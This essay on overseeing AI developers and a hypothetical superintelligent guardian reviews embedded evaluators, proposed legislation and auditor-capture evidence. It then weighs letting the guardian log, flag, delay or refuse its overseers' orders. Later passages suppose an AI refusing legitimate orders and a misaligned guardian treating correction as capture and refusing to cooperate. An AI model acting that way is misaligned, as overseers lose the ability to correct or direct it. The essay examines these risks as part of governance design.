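Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has placed six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

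A law could replace these voluntary terms. Three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would impose safety requirements on developers of advanced AI, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

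| Monitors | Who pays | Who may redact | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, with equipment and workspace from Anthropic | Anthropic, but METR can disclose that it did so | Anthropic, because the arrangement is voluntary |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with computing costs and equipment covered by OpenAI | OpenAI, but its board's safety committee sees everything | It lapses after six weeks unless both sides agree to continue |
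| Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act | Presumably taxpayers | Depends on the final text | Congress, by changing the law |

The best evidence on who should pay overseers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random sample of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the payments from the effects of the other changes.

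De Chiara and Schwarz's model does give a reason to be wary of a bill that Anthropic drafted. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But a company that also chose its evaluator could hire a more lenient one the next time. Evaluators would notice which of their competitors kept getting work, much as experts in the model notice which predecessors got good jobs.

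METR avoids this incentive because it relies on donations, though it says AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an auditor with such ties would have to withdraw. A company can also try to buy its monitor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, one of its four assessors, which turned it down.

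SE Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This seems too strong, because a monitor that cannot give orders can still matter by publishing an unwelcome finding. But a company is most likely to end a monitor's access just when the monitor is about to find something serious. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations similarly said in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow (ARI, 2026).

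Permanent access backed by law isn't enough either, as bank examiners have shown. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a set of trades. The New York Times reported that two regulators had around 110 staff embedded in the bank, but none in the offices of the unit that made the trades. At the New York Fed, some examiners had the access they needed but still deferred to the banks.

For a guardian, the charter should probably give the monitors their own fund and let them choose which instructions to examine. A court, not the overseers, would decide what the monitors had to redact and whether a monitor should lose access. The monitors would also need to rotate, since they would see the same nine overseers every day.

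### A guardian that resists its overseers

The guardian could do much of the monitors' work itself, and it would have no career to protect or friends in the industry. The overseers could still switch off this monitoring unless the charter put it beyond their control. But any power that works against captured overseers would also work against honest ones, because both hold the same office and often give the same kinds of orders. Nobody has tried this arrangement, so claims about its merits are inferences.

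The least dangerous power would be to keep and publish a record. The guardian would log every instruction, along with any warning it had given, and refuse to delete anything. If an instruction was too dangerous to publish, the guardian could publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, and release the text itself 20 years later. If somebody changed the text in the meantime, it would no longer match the code.

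Publishing the overseers' instructions to the guardian could hamper honest overseers. If they asked it to investigate whether a government was secretly building a banned weapon, publishing the instruction would warn that government. The charter would therefore need an exception for secret investigations, which captured overseers could try to use to hide favours. If each overseer's votes were also published, an interest group could use them to check that an overseer had kept a bargain before rewarding them. It may be better to publish the decision and the reasons for it but keep individual votes secret, although this would make it harder to hold a particular overseer responsible.

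A guardian could also flag patterns that favour one group, but somebody has to define those patterns. Suppose companies and universities each make 100 requests. The companies make 80 routine requests and 20 dangerous ones, while the universities make 20 routine requests and 80 dangerous ones. The overseers approve 90% of routine requests and 10% of dangerous ones, whoever makes them, so they approve 74 requests from companies and 26 from universities.

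A guardian that compared the totals would accuse these overseers of favouring companies, although they had treated everyone the same. If it compared routine and dangerous requests separately, it would find nothing wrong. But if the companies had spent years persuading the overseers to classify their work as routine, that comparison would not reveal the favouritism, because it took place in the classification. The guardian could classify the requests itself, but it would need a standard for what counts as dangerous, and the companies would try to influence that standard instead.

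False alarms would do limited damage if a flag led only to a public explanation or a court review, but much more if the guardian could refuse orders. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 orders result from capture, and the guardian recognises 90% of these but mistakes 5% of honest orders for captured ones. It would refuse 45 captured orders and about 48 honest ones, so slightly more than half of its refusals would be wrong.

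A superintelligence might make far fewer factual mistakes, but whether an order serves the public is only partly a factual question. The exemption discussed earlier, for example, would save 2,000 lives at a small risk of a pandemic. A guardian told to minimise expected deaths would accept the order, while one told to give extra weight to enormous disasters might refuse it. Honest overseers could take either view. If the guardian can overrule them, the real decision belongs to whoever wrote its definition of the public interest, possibly a century earlier.

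Refusal also weakens protection against a mistake by the guardian's builders. So far the guardian has been assumed to be aligned, but its builders couldn't be certain of this. A misaligned guardian could call any attempt to correct it a sign of capture and refuse to cooperate.

A narrow list of forbidden orders would avoid much of this trouble. The guardian could refuse to delete its log, extend the overseers' terms or spy on the judges who review them. Such orders are fairly easy to define, and honest overseers would rarely need to give them. But the list would help more against a coup than against capture. It would not have blocked the five exemptions for virus laboratories or the vote not to review them.

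The guardian could delay orders that fall within the overseers' powers instead of refusing them. It might put a suspicious exemption on hold for 30 days while a court examined it. This gives the guardian much less power than a right to refuse would, but delay has a downside too. The first exemption in that example, for vaccine research during an outbreak, was expected to save 20,000 lives a year, so at that rate a 30-day hold would lead to about 1,600 deaths.

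The charter could let a larger body lift the hold early, for example by a two-thirds vote of a 200-member assembly. A company that had captured five of the nine overseers would then also need the votes of 134 assembly members. Honest overseers facing an outbreak would need the same 134 votes, and anyone who profited from keeping the hold could block them with only 67.
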